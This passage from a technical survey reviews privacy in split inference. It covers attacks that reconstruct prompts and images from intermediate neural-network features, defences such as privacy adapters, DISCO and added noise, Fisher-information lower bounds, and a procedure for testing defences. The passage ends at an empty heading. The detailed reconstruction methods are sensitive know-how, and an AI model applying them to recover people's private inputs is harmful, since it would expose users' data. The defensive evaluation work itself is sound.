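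One of the paper's examples suggests that plenty of information remains in the protected features. The prompt was a question about why some people enjoy being scared by horror movies and roller coasters while others avoid them. With PriPert at its strongest setting, ActInv recovered gibberish, but the language model's answer still mentioned horror movies and roller coasters. The server produced that answer from the protected features, so they must still have contained the subject of the question. The server can also read the answer, which often repeats much of the prompt. No perturbation can prevent this if the server writes the answer and the answer is to be useful.

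### Training adapters against a simulated attacker

The defence of Noorbakhsh and colleagues, published in June 2026, tries to remove information about the tokens instead of misleading one attack. They insert a small trainable network, called a privacy adapter, after each of the first four blocks. It squeezes each vector $h$ of 4,096 features down to $r$ numbers and expands it again:

$$G(h)=\mathrm{LN}\bigl(W_{\text{up}}\,\mathrm{GELU}(\mathrm{LN}(W_{\text{down}}\,h))\bigr)$$

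LN rescales the vector and GELU is a standard nonlinear function. The output replaces $h$. Many adapters add their output to $h$ instead, but if the added part varies slowly enough, the change is one-to-one and removes no information (see the section on optimisation). When Noorbakhsh and colleagues tested such an additive adapter, the attacker trained alongside it fell to about 50% accuracy, but a newly trained attacker recovered more than 85% of the tokens.

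The aim is to minimise the mutual information between the prompt and the features while keeping the model good at predicting the next token. A simulated attacker, which guesses each token from the feature vector at its position, stands in for the mutual information. Training alternates three updates of this attacker with one update of the adapters, which minimise

$$-\lambda\cdot(\text{attacker's loss})+(1-\lambda)\cdot(\text{next-token loss})$$

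At $\lambda=0$, the adapters are trained only for prediction. A larger $\lambda$ makes the tokens harder to guess but lowers the model's performance more. The language model itself stays frozen, but training the adapters still requires gradients through every layer of the server network, because the next-token loss depends on that network's output. This is possible with a published model such as LLaMA-2, but not with one available only through queries. With a small Jetson computer as the device, the adapters added 5.6% to 8.4% to the total delay at inference.

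The following table gives the accuracy of a newly trained attacker, followed by perplexity, for LLaMA-2-7B with $r=256$.

| Strength of the defence | Airline reviews | Medical questions | Legal cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 92.4%, 33.7 | 88.7%, 25.9 | 96.7%, 7.8 |
| λ = 0.1 | 91.5%, 38.0 | 83.5%, 34.1 | 92.9%, 9.4 |
| λ = 0.5 | 63.4%, 90.1 | 53.7%, 60.1 | 53.8%, 11.9 |
| λ = 0.9 | 38.9%, 95.9 | 34.8%, 82.6 | 34.5%, 30.9 |

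The legal cases show the best trade-off. At $\lambda=0.5$ the attacker loses 43 points, and perplexity is about 1.5 times as high. On the airline reviews perplexity is 2.7 times as high, so the model gives the correct next token, on a geometric average, a little over a third of its previous probability. Noorbakhsh and colleagues don't report how this affects the quality of answers. An owner would have to try values of $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 0.5, because most of the change happens there.

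Mistral-7B gave an even better result on medical questions. With $r=256$ and $\lambda=0.5$, attack accuracy fell from 87.1% to 60.8%, while perplexity rose only from 29.4 to 30.1. With $r=1{,}024$, perplexity was slightly lower than without the defence. The adapters may have partly adjusted the model to medical text during training, which would hide some of the damage they do. No training runs were repeated, so it is hard to say how much of the difference between models is due to chance.

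When comparing the adapters with other defences, Noorbakhsh and colleagues report attack accuracies of 50.8%, 51.0% and 51.2% at $\lambda=0.5$. These figures match the accuracy of the simulated attacker trained alongside the adapters, not that of the new attacker in the table above. The difference matters most for the airline reviews, where the new attacker's accuracy is 63.4%. With Laplace noise of scale 0.1, attack accuracy on these reviews was 64.9% and perplexity was 75.2, so the adapters' advantage there disappears. On legal cases, the adapters remain clearly better than this noise, which gave an attack accuracy of 85.8% and a perplexity of 17.4.

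The paper also argues that the adapters mainly hide sensitive words, defined as everything except the 118 most common words and punctuation marks. At $\lambda=0.9$ it reports that an attacker recovers 54% to 58% of sensitive tokens and at least 88% of common ones. But the overall accuracies for the same model and setting are below 50%, and an overall accuracy can't be lower than both of its parts. The examples also raise doubts about the scoring, which counts "Gangrene" as protected when the attacker recovers "gangrene", and "patients" as protected when the attacker recovers "individuals", although a reader would still learn the diagnosis.

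The narrow layer provides little protection by itself, because 256 numbers at 16 bits each hold 4,096 bits, and 15 bits are enough to identify any of LLaMA-2's 32,000 tokens. Noorbakhsh and colleagues compressed the features to 256 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variation, and the attacker still recovered 87.2% of the tokens in the airline reviews. Politis and Pappas reduced GPT-2's 768 features per token to between 64 and 256. An attacker who knew the compressor and searched through it recovered between 19% and 69% of tokens, depending on the depth of the split. Most of the adapters' protection therefore has to come from training against the simulated attacker, and depends on how good that attacker is.

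The simulated attacker reads one position at a time, although the language model's attention layers spread information about each token across later positions. Noorbakhsh and colleagues leave to future work an attacker that also uses the tokens it has already recovered, which could do considerably better. Politis and Pappas applied a simple decoder to each position separately on undefended GPT-2 and recovered 63% of tokens from Wikipedia text. In a separate experiment at the same depth, their attacker took 32 candidates per position from a similar decoder, ran them through the on-device layers, kept the sequences whose features matched best, and recovered 94% of tokens. A server that knows the adapters' weights could do the same with protected features, and prompts longer than the 32 tokens tested would give it more context.

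## Lower bounds on reconstruction error that hold for every attacker

Most of the evidence for these defenses so far comes from attacks that did badly, and a better attack might do well. InstaHide, a method for disguising training images, mixes each private image with several others and randomly flips the signs of the pixels. Its designers published 5,000 disguised images as a challenge. In *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?* (2020), Carlini, Deng and colleagues took the absolute value of every pixel to undo the sign flips, and recovered nearly identical copies of all 100 private images used in the challenge.

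A lower bound is a number that an attacker's average error provably cannot fall below, whatever method the attacker uses. This guarantee applies only if the proof's assumptions about the images and the on-device network hold. The true error may be far above the bound, so a low bound doesn't mean that the features are easy to invert.

### Fisher information and what the attacker already knows

Suppose the device sends one noisy feature, $z'=ax+\sigma n$, where $x$ is a single pixel value and $n$ is standard normal noise. Fisher information measures how strongly the probability of each $z'$ responds to a slight change in $x$:

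$$I(x)=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial}{\partial x}\log p(z'\mid x)\right)^2\right]$$

For this feature, the Fisher information $I(x)$ equals $a^2/\sigma^2$, so it is high when the feature responds strongly to the pixel or has little noise. By the Cramér-Rao bound, any unbiased attacker, meaning one whose guesses are right on average for every $x$, has a mean squared error of at least $1/I(x)$. With $a=2$ and $\sigma=0.1$, the information is 400 and the error is at least 0.0025.

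Real attackers are biased because they use what they know about images. An attacker who always guesses the average pixel value has the same error however strong the noise is, while $1/I(x)$ grows without limit. The van Trees inequality covers these attackers too, by adding a term for prior knowledge:

$$\mathbb{E}(\hat x-x)^2\ge\frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[I(x)]+S},\qquad S=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{d}{dx}\log\pi(x)\right)^2\right]$$

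Here $\pi$ is the probability density of the pixel values. For a normal distribution with variance $\tau^2$, $S=1/\tau^2$, so values that are easy to guess have a large $S$ and a low bound.

The proof takes three steps. Let $s$ be the derivative of $\log p(z',x)$ with respect to $x$, where $p(z',x)$ is the joint density.

1. Integration by parts gives $\mathbb{E}[(\hat x-x)s]=1$, provided that the density falls to zero at the ends. The attacker computes $\hat x$ from $z'$ alone, so with $z'$ fixed, the derivative of $\hat x-x$ is −1 for every attack.
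2. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then gives $1\le\mathbb{E}(\hat x-x)^2\cdot\mathbb{E}[s^2]$.
3. Since $\log p(z',x)=\log p(z'\mid x)+\log\pi(x)$, the derivative $s$ has two parts. Their product averages to zero, so $\mathbb{E}[s^2]=\mathbb{E}[I(x)]+S$.

The result holds for every attacker because of the first step, whereas PriPert's theorem covers only attackers who reproduce the received features exactly. In the earlier two-coordinate example, noise of 0.063 on $x_1$ gives an information of about 252, and $S=1$, so the bound is $1/253$, or about 0.004. This equals the best attacker's error.

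### The bound for a whole image

Maeng, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Bounding the Invertibility of Privacy-preserving Instance Encoding using Fisher Information*, applied the inequality to split networks. Let $d$ be the number of pixel values and $J(x)$ the matrix of derivatives of the features with respect to them. If the device adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to every feature, the Fisher information is a matrix, $I(x)=J(x)^\top J(x)/\sigma^2$. The prior term is also a matrix, $S=\mathbb{E}[\nabla\log\pi(x)\,\nabla\log\pi(x)^\top]$. Every attacker then satisfies

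$$\frac{1}{d}\,\mathbb{E}\|\hat x-x\|^2\;\ge\;\frac{d}{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Tr}\,I(x)]+\mathrm{Tr}\,S}$$

$\mathrm{Tr}\,I(x)$, the sum of the diagonal entries of $I(x)$, equals the sum of all the squared derivatives divided by $\sigma^2$. The attacker may know the on-device network, the noise level and the distribution of images, but not the noise values that the device drew. The derivatives have to exist, so Maeng and colleagues replaced ReLU and max pooling with smoother functions.

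The first test of the bound used artificial data for which $S$ can be calculated exactly. Each input was 784 independent normal values with a standard deviation of 0.05, projected onto 10,000 noisy features. The error of an attack that used the distribution of the data fell below the Cramér-Rao limit but never below the new bound. As the noise increased, the bound approached 0.0025, the error of always guessing the mean.

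### Treating each direction separately

This bound adds up the information in all directions before taking the reciprocal, so a single exposed direction can hide the fact that the others are well protected. In August 2026, Hwang, Li and Maeng, in *Spectrum-Aware Bounds on Invertibility for Privacy-Enhancing Instance Encoding*, proved a version that takes the reciprocals first:

$$\frac{1}{d}\,\mathbb{E}\|\hat x-x\|^2\;\ge\;\frac{1}{d}\,\mathrm{Tr}\Bigl(\bigl(\mathbb{E}[I(x)]+S\bigr)^{-1}\Bigr)$$

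In the two-coordinate example, suppose the device adds noise of 0.063 to $x_1$ and doesn't send $x_2$. The matrix $\mathbb{E}[I(x)]+S$ then has eigenvalues 253 and 1. The older bound is $2/(253+1)$, about 0.008. The newer bound is $\tfrac12(1/253+1/1)$, about 0.502, which equals the best attacker's average error.

In this example, the reciprocals of the eigenvalues are the attacker's errors on the two coordinates. The older bound is their harmonic mean, and the spectrum-aware bound is their arithmetic mean. The conditional entropy bound from the section on removing information is their geometric mean, 0.063, so it lies between the other two. The three bounds are equal only when the attacker's error is the same in every direction. For data that aren't normally distributed, even the spectrum-aware bound can be well below the true error.

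### Networks that add no noise

Many defences send features without noise, which makes the Fisher information infinite and the older bound zero. Hwang and colleagues therefore prove a separate bound for this case:

$$\frac{1}{d}\,\mathbb{E}\|\hat x-x\|^2\;\ge\;\frac{1}{d}\,\mathrm{Tr}\bigl((U^\top S\,U)^{-1}\bigr)$$

The columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the directions in which any image can move without changing the features that the on-device network computes. The attacker can therefore only guess the image's component along these directions, using the rest of the image and knowledge of typical images.

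For example, a device that replaces each block of four pixels with its average discards three of every four directions. If the pixels were independent normal values with variance $v$, the bound would be $0.75v$. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are similar, so $S$ is large in most of the discarded directions and the bound is much lower.

The bound is above 0 only if the network ignores the same directions for every image, which is a strict condition. Suppose $x$ is a standard normal number and the device sends $x^2$. The attacker can't tell $x$ from $-x$, so the best guess is 0 and the error is 1, as large as if the device had sent nothing. But the derivative $2x$ is zero only at $x=0$, so there is no direction that the network always ignores, and the bound is 0. The bound therefore misses much of the protection that many-to-one maps can give.

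Hwang and colleagues also extend their bounds to LPIPS and other metrics that compare two images by the distance between their features $\Psi(x)$ in some network. Without noise, the bound is

$$\mathbb{E}\|\Psi(\hat x)-\Psi(x)\|^2\;\ge\;\frac{\bigl(\mathbb{E}\|J_\Psi P\|_F^2\bigr)^2}{\mathbb{E}\|t\|^2}$$

where $J_\Psi$ contains the derivatives of $\Psi$, $P$ keeps only the discarded directions, and $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ adds up the squared entries of a matrix. The vector $t$ combines the curvature of $\Psi$ in those directions with the slope of the images' log density. The numerator is large when the metric responds strongly to what the device discarded, so losing outlines can count for more than losing faint grain.

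### Tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Photographs occupy a thin region of the space of all possible pixel arrangements and don't have the smooth density that the proofs require. Both groups therefore added Gaussian noise to every image, a step they call smoothing, before running the network, and applied the bound to the noisy image. The table gives the standard deviation of this noise on a pixel scale of 0 to 1.

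| Test | Smoothing | Did any attack beat the bound? |
|---|---|---|
| Maeng and colleagues, MNIST and CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | No |
| Maeng and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 0.01 | Yes, when the features had very little noise |
| Hwang and colleagues, feature noise of 0.001 | 0.1 | No |
| Hwang and colleagues, no feature noise, cutoff of 0.0001 | 0.1 | No |
| Hwang and colleagues, no feature noise, cutoff of 0.01 | 0.1 | Yes |

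The cutoff determines which directions count as discarded. Estimated eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero, so Hwang and colleagues treated any below a certain fraction of the largest as zero. A cutoff of zero is the safe choice, but it gave very loose bounds. Any higher cutoff can count a direction as discarded when the features still carry a little information about it, so the noise-free results support a rule of thumb more than they confirm the theorem.

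On linear encoders, which multiply the image by a matrix, the spectrum-aware bound was reasonably close to the attackers' error in most cases. It rose sharply once the device sent fewer features than there were pixel values, while the older bound stayed far too low. The LPIPS bound also held but was looser and almost flat in that range, so it is little help in estimating how much protection a stronger defence adds.

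The bounds were loosest for trained networks split at a middle or late layer, the cases most relevant to split inference. Hwang and colleagues attacked these networks only by searching for the input. A trained decoder had done better than this search on linear encoders that sent fewer features than the image had pixel values, so a better attack might show that the bounds are tighter than they look. Each MNIST and CIFAR-10 result averages only 16 images.

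Smoothing also limits how much error the older bound can guarantee. Suppose the best denoiser could remove 80% of the variance of the smoothing noise. A standard identity then gives $\mathrm{Tr}\,S=0.8\,d/\sigma_s^2$, where $\sigma_s$ is the smoothing level, so the bound can't exceed $1.25\,\sigma_s^2$ even if the device sends nothing. This limit is 0.078 (a PSNR of 11 dB) at $\sigma_s=0.25$, but only 0.000125 (39 dB) at $\sigma_s=0.01$. The spectrum-aware bound can be higher, but both bounds count failure to reproduce the smoothing noise as error, and that error doesn't protect anyone in the picture.

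The prior term $S$ is also uncertain, because nobody knows the density of photographs. Both groups estimated the density's slope with a neural network. If the estimate of $S$ is too small, the calculated bound is too high and overstates the protection. Hwang and colleagues used a public diffusion model and checked whether their estimate met the necessary condition that $S$ is at least as large as the inverse of the images' covariance matrix in every direction. Their estimate violated this in some directions, though less often and less severely than the estimate from the network trained with the older method. For photographs, the computed number is therefore only an estimate of the bound.

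Hwang and colleagues also compared the bound with its ceiling, the value it would have if the features revealed nothing. On CIFAR-10, reconstructions showed little once the bound was within about 1% of the ceiling. On MNIST, some digits were still readable when the bound was 0.5% below it. A working classifier needs enough information to identify the digit, about 3.3 bits, and an attacker who knows only that a digit is a 7 can draw the average 7, which looks much like the original. An owner therefore can't judge a defence by the absolute value of the bound, and the safe distance from the ceiling depends on the kind of image.

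### From a target error to a loss of accuracy

An owner can use a bound to set the noise in four steps:

1. Choose a target $t$ for the average squared error per pixel value. It has to be below the ceiling.
2. Estimate $S$ and the average of $J^\top J$ on sample images. Hwang and colleagues found that using more than 256 images for $J^\top J$ changed their results little.
3. Solve for the noise. The older bound gives
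$$\sigma^2=\frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Tr}(J^\top J)]}{d/t-\mathrm{Tr}\,S}$$
The spectrum-aware bound has no such formula, but it rises with $\sigma$, so the owner can try values and narrow them down.
4. Add this noise and measure accuracy on images that played no part in training.

The choice of bound can greatly affect accuracy. Suppose the device in the two-coordinate example sends only $x_1$, and the owner wants an average error of at least 0.25. The older formula gives $\sigma^2=1/(8-2)$, so $\sigma$ is 0.41, and this noise changes 12.3% of the answers. The spectrum-aware bound is already at least 0.5 because of the missing coordinate, so the owner doesn't need to add noise and loses no accuracy.

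The formula for $I(x)$ assumes that $\sigma$ is the same for every image. If the device computes a new $\sigma$ from each image's derivatives, an attacker can estimate the noise level from the features and learn something about the image. This also applies to the noise that InfoDecom (Deng et al.) calibrates with Fisher information.

Maeng and colleagues measured the loss of accuracy at fixed values of $d/\mathrm{Tr}\,I(x)$, the Cramér-Rao lower bound on an unbiased attacker's error. For images, an attacker who always guesses the mean has an error far below 10, so the table's settings of 10 and 100 describe the noise level and not a guaranteed error. The "retrained" networks had a narrow layer at the split, were trained with noise, and learned to keep the features strong relative to the noise.

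| Network and split point | Undefended accuracy | Plain noise, setting 10 | Retrained, setting 10 | Retrained, setting 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (CIFAR-10), first layer | 92.70% | 10.70% | 74.44% | 57.97% |
| ResNet-18, after block 4 | 92.70% | 22.11% | 91.35% | 84.27% |
| ResNet-18, after block 6 | 92.70% | 78.48% | 92.35% | 87.58% |
| DistilBERT (film reviews), early | 91.04% | 50.80% | 82.80% | 81.88% |
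| DistilBERT, middle | 91.04% | 76.61% | 83.03% | 82.22% |
| DistilBERT, late | 91.04% | 90.25% | 83.03% | 82.82% |

With retraining, ResNet-18 loses at most two points of accuracy at the weaker setting if the split is after block 4 or later. The loss is far larger if the server network can't be retrained. DistilBERT, a small language model, loses about eight points after retraining almost regardless of the noise, so the narrow layer is probably the main cause. At the late split, plain noise works better than retraining and loses only 0.79 points. A film recommender's AUC was 0.8228 undefended, 0.8251 at setting 10 and 0.8081 at setting 100.

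A separate experiment measured accuracy at target reconstruction errors set in ordinary pixel units. With plain noise after block 4 of ResNet-18, accuracy was 92.52% for a target error of 0.001 (30 dB) and 87.52% for 0.01 (20 dB), compared with about 93.1% under much weaker noise. These targets also apply only to unbiased attackers, so an attacker who knows what photographs look like could achieve a lower error.

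Noise set by differential privacy for the same targets reduced accuracy to 46.46% and 33%, because it has to cover the worst possible input. The exact gap is uncertain because the printed formula for the differential privacy noise gives the variance but labels it the standard deviation.

### What an average pixel error leaves unprotected

These bounds are averages over all images, so some visitors may still be completely exposed. No such bound can hold for one particular image, because an attacker who always guesses that image will be exactly right whenever it is the one sent. Maeng and colleagues suggest calculating the Fisher information for each image to find the badly exposed ones, which the device could withhold.

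A person can also be recognisable in a reconstruction with high pixel error. If a reconstruction is perfect except that every pixel is too bright by 0.2, its squared error is 0.04 and its PSNR is 14 dB, but the face is still recognisable, so a lower bound of 0.04 doesn't rule out identification. An LPIPS bound is closer to what the owner cares about, but even a tight one would limit only visual similarity, not the chance of recognition.

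Repeated frames of an unchanged scene weaken the guarantee further, because $n$ copies with fresh noise have $n$ times the Fisher information of one.

The bounds also don't apply directly to prompts, because tokens are discrete and have no density. An owner could calculate a bound for the embeddings, but an attacker can round a slightly wrong embedding to the right token. In Maeng and colleagues' DistilBERT example, for instance, the attack on the early split still recovered "often affecting journey" from a review at setting 1, but produced gibberish at setting 10.

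### Why a defence can't hide every difference

An owner might prefer a guarantee that covers every image and every kind of information. Carlini and colleagues define such a guarantee using a game. The attacker picks two images with the same correct label, receives the encoding of one, and must guess which image was encoded. An encoding is strongly private if no efficient attacker does noticeably better than chance.

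They prove that an encoding can't meet this standard and also be useful for many different tasks. They study encodings for training, but the argument concerns what a single encoded image reveals. Suppose models can answer 100 unrelated yes-or-no questions from the encoding, each with 75% accuracy. Two random images have different answers to about 50 of them. To tell which of the two was encoded, the attacker runs the models on the encoding and picks the image whose true answers match more of the results. If the models' errors are independent, the attacker picks the wrong image less than 0.1% of the time. The attacker can therefore tell images apart using the same models that make the encoding useful.

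With a single task, the device could avoid this problem by sending only the correct label, which is the same for both images. Carlini and colleagues prove that there is almost no other way to avoid it. If a useful encoding hides nearly all differences within each class, someone could efficiently extract an almost perfect classifier from it, so a device that could produce such an encoding would have little need for a server.

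The theorem allows weaker guarantees because telling two known images apart is much easier than reconstructing an unknown one. One bit, such as whether the person wears a hat, may reveal which of two photographs the device encoded, but it isn't enough to reconstruct the face. Carlini and colleagues state that their result doesn't rule out protection against reconstruction, which bounds on average error are meant to provide. Xiao, Suh and Devadas study a more general approach in *Formal Privacy Proof of Data Encoding* (2024), but according to Hwang and colleagues, nobody has tested its bound against realistic attacks.

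### Propose-test-release: hiding an image among similar ones

Singh, Vepakomma and colleagues, in *Posthoc privacy guarantees for collaborative inference with modified Propose-Test-Release* (2023), offer another weaker guarantee. They apply the condition of differential privacy, with its $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, only to pairs of images within a distance $R$ of each other. The server may learn that a picture shows a shoe, but it can't tell with confidence which of many similar shoes it is. Because pixel distance is a poor guide to similarity, Singh and colleagues measure distance between short codes from a pretrained autoencoder, with 8 numbers for small greyscale images and 10 for faces.

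The amount of noise needed depends on how much the on-device network's output can change within this neighbourhood. A limit that holds for every possible image would be very hard to compute and would usually require too much noise. A limit computed for the current image would reveal something about it through the noise level. The method, a modified form of an older technique called propose-test-release, avoids both problems:

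1. Propose a limit $\Delta$ on how fast the output can change as the code changes. Singh and colleagues use the mean rate on training images plus three standard deviations.
2. For the current image, search for the largest neighbourhood in which the limit holds, and halve its radius. If the limit fails even within $R$, use 0.
3. Add Laplace noise to this number and compare it with a threshold.
4. If the number is below the threshold, send nothing. Otherwise send the network's output with Laplace noise set by $\Delta$ and $\varepsilon$.

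The test and the noisy output each use $\varepsilon$, so the full guarantee is $2\varepsilon$. If the proposed limit is wrong for an image, the test still passes with probability $\delta/2$. Singh and colleagues set $\delta$ to 0.05, so this probability is 2.5%, which is high for a formal guarantee.

The table gives the accuracy of their strongest combination of training methods. The figures for full images come from the paper's *Supplementary Material* (2023).

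| Dataset | Full images | Codes, no defence | ε = 10 | ε = 5 | ε = 2 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 99% | 93.0% | 91.2% | 89.1% | 75.1% | 51.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 92% | 78.1% | 69.5% | 67.8% | 55.4% | 37.1% |
| UTKFace (faces, two classes) | 89% | 73.2% | 70.0% | 70.0% | 69.0% | 65.0% |

Compressing the images into short codes loses 6 to 16 points of accuracy, so the method exceeds a two-point limit before it adds any noise. At $\varepsilon=1$, seeing the features can change an attacker's odds between two similar images by a factor of at most about 7, leaving $\delta$ aside. At $\varepsilon=5$ the factor is about 22,000, so the settings that keep most of the remaining accuracy guarantee very little protection.

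The device also takes 2 seconds per MNIST image and 3.5 seconds per face on an ordinary processor. Computation time grows exponentially with the length of the code, and the method works only for networks with ReLU activations. Unusual images are more likely to fail the test, so a visitor who looks unlike the people in the training data may get no answer.

Unlike an average error, the guarantee covers each image the device sends, but its meaning depends on $R$. Singh and colleagues chose $R$ by looking at which images lie close together in the code space. With $R=0.1$ on faces, a decoder's reconstructions had an SSIM of 0.519 at $\varepsilon=10$ and 0.481 at $\varepsilon=1$. Most of the damage to the pictures therefore probably comes from reducing each face to ten numbers rather than from the noise that provides the guarantee.

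## Testing a defence before relying on it

Provable bounds are usually too loose to show whether a particular camera is safe, so most owners will have to test a defence by attacking it. A successful attack proves that the defence fails, but a failed one is much weaker evidence that it works, because somebody else may have a better attack. Many published defences looked strong mainly because they were tested with weak attacks, and a careful test can at least avoid that mistake.

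An owner can run the test in this order:

1. Write down the utility budget and the privacy threshold before seeing any results.
2. Attack the undefended features, and check that the attack works.
3. Retrain or adapt the attack on defended features.
4. Do this with a learned decoder, a search, and an attack that uses a pretrained image generator.
5. Measure the loss of accuracy on new data, for every task and every group of inputs that matters.
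6. Report the worst results next to the averages, and judge the defence by the strongest attack.

### Setting the privacy threshold

The threshold should be based on what the owner wants to hide. For a door camera, the measure could be how often a face-recognition network picks the right person from a reconstruction. Hoefler and colleagues measured a rate of 38.4% without a defence, and an owner might require that no attack exceeds 2%.

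The measured rate is an estimate, so the owner should compare the threshold with an upper confidence limit. A one-sided 95% upper limit is calculated so that it lies above the true rate in at least 95% of such tests. With 1,000 reconstructed faces, an attack that is right 12 times has an upper limit of about 1.9%, which meets the threshold, but one that is right 13 times has a limit of just over 2%, which does not.

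The owner also has to work out what an attacker could guess from the server's answer alone. If the answer narrows the possible visitors to 20 people, a random guess among them is right 5% of the time, so no change to the features could meet a 2% threshold.

### Verdicts that stronger attacks overturned

In 2022, Yang, Li and colleagues, in *Measuring Data Reconstruction Defenses in Collaborative Inference Systems*, tested three defences: training against a simulated attacker, Laplace noise and dropout. They added a cleaning step to the usual decoder:

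1. The attacker trains their own copy of the classifier without a defence.
2. They run the same images through the defended on-device network and through this copy, and train a network to turn the defended features into the clean ones.
3. They train a decoder on the cleaned features, alternating with step 2.

With ResNet-50 split after its second block, an ordinary decoder reconstructed photographs of faces with an SSIM of 0.785 when there was no defence and 0.370 when the network had been trained with a simulated attacker. Adding the cleaning step raised SSIM from 0.370 to 0.618 against that network, from 0.289 to 0.500 against noise, and from 0.416 to 0.591 against dropout.

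The cleaned features are computed from the defended ones, so they can't contain more information about the image. The ordinary decoder must therefore have missed much of the information in the defended features, even though it was trained on them. A fair test requires more than retraining one decoder.

The same experiments also measured how much the protection reduced accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with an early split, the mildest training against a simulated attacker gave 83.1% accuracy but hardly any protection (SSIM 0.945). Doubling the weight on privacy lowered accuracy to 79.8% and the ordinary decoder's SSIM to 0.457, but the cleaning step raised the SSIM back to 0.678.

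Yang and colleagues found little to gain from cleaning at deep splits. After the last pooling layer of ResNet-50, SSIM rose by only 0.015.

A year later, Li, Yang and colleagues, in *GAN You See Me?*, replaced the search over pixels with a search over the inputs of StyleGAN, a generator that produces realistic faces. The attacker needs the weights of $f_c$ and a generator trained on similar images, and many face generators are available online. On an undefended ResNet-18 split after its third block, the new search achieved an LPIPS of 0.140, compared with 0.298 for the best earlier search. At a deeper split, where the earlier searches recovered nothing useful, it produced faces that closely resembled the originals. Li and colleagues also tested the attack against seven defences and report that it could reveal private information despite all of them.

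*Revisiting the Privacy Risks of Split Inference* describes a 2025 version of the attack that searches deeper inside the generator. After finding a good input, it adjusts the output of each generator block in turn, from the blocks that set the overall shape of the face to those that add fine detail. It limits the size of each adjustment because the images otherwise stop looking real. On faces of 64 by 64 pixels with an early split, the reconstructions had an SSIM of 0.945 without a defence, 0.922 under DISCO, 0.785 under NoPeek, and 0.929 under a defence that trains the network to give images of the same class similar features.

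DISCO dropped only a tenth of the channels in that test, so the high score doesn't show that stronger settings fail too. The comparison also omits the accuracy of the defended networks, so an owner can't tell how much accuracy each defence lost.

### DRAG: the attack has to work without a defence

The attack in *DRAG* uses Stable Diffusion to search for the input. It starts from random noise and removes the noise in 250 stages, repeating each stage 16 times. At every repetition, it estimates the finished picture, runs that estimate through $f_c$, and adjusts the next picture to bring its features closer to the received ones. An attack on the image network CLIP-ViT-B/16 took about 33 minutes.

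The table gives the average LPIPS over 30 images for several attacks on undefended features from this network. A lower LPIPS means a closer match to the original image.

| Attack | Layer 0 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 | Layer 9 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, total variation as prior | 0.071 | 0.091 | 0.261 | 0.513 | 0.590 |
| Search, untrained network as prior | 0.024 | 0.021 | 0.078 | 0.214 | 0.602 |
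| Search, StyleGAN as prior | 0.147 | 0.056 | 0.135 | 0.431 | 0.579 |
| Learned decoder | 0.011 | 0.035 | 0.180 | 0.299 | 0.362 |
| DRAG | 0.049 | 0.037 | 0.047 | 0.097 | 0.186 |

The main reason to try all three kinds of attack is that none is best at every layer. The decoder does best at layer 0, a search without a pretrained generator at layer 3, and DRAG from layer 6 on. Starting DRAG from the decoder's picture lowers LPIPS at layer 12 further, to 0.169.

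At layer 12, the three older searches fail even without a defence. An owner who split the network there and tested a defence with one of these searches would see the attack fail and wrongly credit the defence. DRAG can also fail without a suitable generator. With one trained only on images of bedrooms, its LPIPS at layer 12 rose from 0.186 to 0.494.

The next step is to adapt the attack to the defence. A decoder adapts by training on defended features, but a search usually has to compare features differently. DISCO sets some channels to zero, and a search that tries to reproduce those zeros is directed towards the wrong image. *DRAG* corrects for this by ignoring channels whose values are small on average. The following results are for layer 12, with half the channels dropped.

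| Attack | Undefended | DISCO, attack not adapted | DISCO, attack adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, total variation as prior | 0.590 | 0.813 | 0.782 |
| Search, untrained network as prior | 0.602 | 0.708 | 0.695 |
| Search, StyleGAN as prior | 0.579 | 0.623 | 0.540 |
| DRAG | 0.186 | 0.745 | 0.378 |

DISCO lowered accuracy on ImageNet from 79.87% to 78.04% and at first seemed to stop DRAG completely. Adapting DRAG to ignore the dropped channels undid about two thirds of that apparent protection. Without the adaptation, DRAG also did worse than the StyleGAN search, so the strongest attack on undefended features may not be the strongest on defended ones.

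Against the adapted attack, DISCO still gave some protection on CLIP but almost none on DINOv2, another vision transformer. It lowered accuracy on DINOv2 by 0.96 points, and the attack reached an LPIPS of 0.147, compared with 0.144 without a defence. NoPeek lowered accuracy by only 0.59 points and raised LPIPS to 0.298. Owners therefore have to test a defence on their own network, because results from a similar one may not apply.

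Thirty images are too few to find rare failures. Suppose a defence completely exposes one image in 20. A test on 30 images would have a 21% chance of including none of the exposed images, and a test on ten would have a 60% chance. A 95% chance of including at least one requires 59 images. The owner should report the share of images on which at least one of the attacks succeeded, because an average over all images can hide rare failures.

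### Flow matching against DISCO

In November 2026, Perera and colleagues tested DISCO against a stronger black-box attack. It uses flow matching, a way of training a network to move random starting points step by step until they become realistic images:

1. A network predicts from the features the average code of all images that could have produced them. It also predicts how uncertain each part of the code is and which neighbouring values vary together.
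2. The attack draws a random code from this prediction.
3. A version of Stable Diffusion moves the code towards that of a realistic image, using the features at every step.
4. A decoder turns the code into a picture.

Every attack was trained and tested on the defended features. The network was ConvNeXt, which had an accuracy of 86.4% without a defence. The experiments also included heavy JPEG compression of the features, a method meant to save bandwidth.

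| Attack | LPIPS: undefended | DISCO | JPEG | Segmentation mAP: undefended | DISCO | JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIA-Flow, alignment only | 0.431 | 0.509 | 0.645 | 29.4% | 22.0% | 7.4% |
| FIA-Flow, one step | 0.201 | 0.260 | 0.364 | 62.7% | 55.0% | 34.2% |
| Flow matching | 0.171 | 0.227 | 0.353 | 65.9% | 60.2% | 37.7% |

DISCO lowered accuracy by 2.0 points, which uses up a two-point budget. It raised LPIPS under the new attack only from 0.171 to 0.227, so that attack still reconstructed images better than the alignment-only attack did without any defence.

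JPEG compression reduced accuracy by 0.8 points and disrupted all three attacks far more. It rounds the features coarsely, so many different feature vectors become identical, and retraining can't recover what the rounding removed. This result comes from one network with one setting of each method, so it doesn't show that compression is a good defence in general. But an owner should probably include ordinary compression in the comparison, because a purpose-built defence ought to outperform it.

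### What a realistic picture reveals

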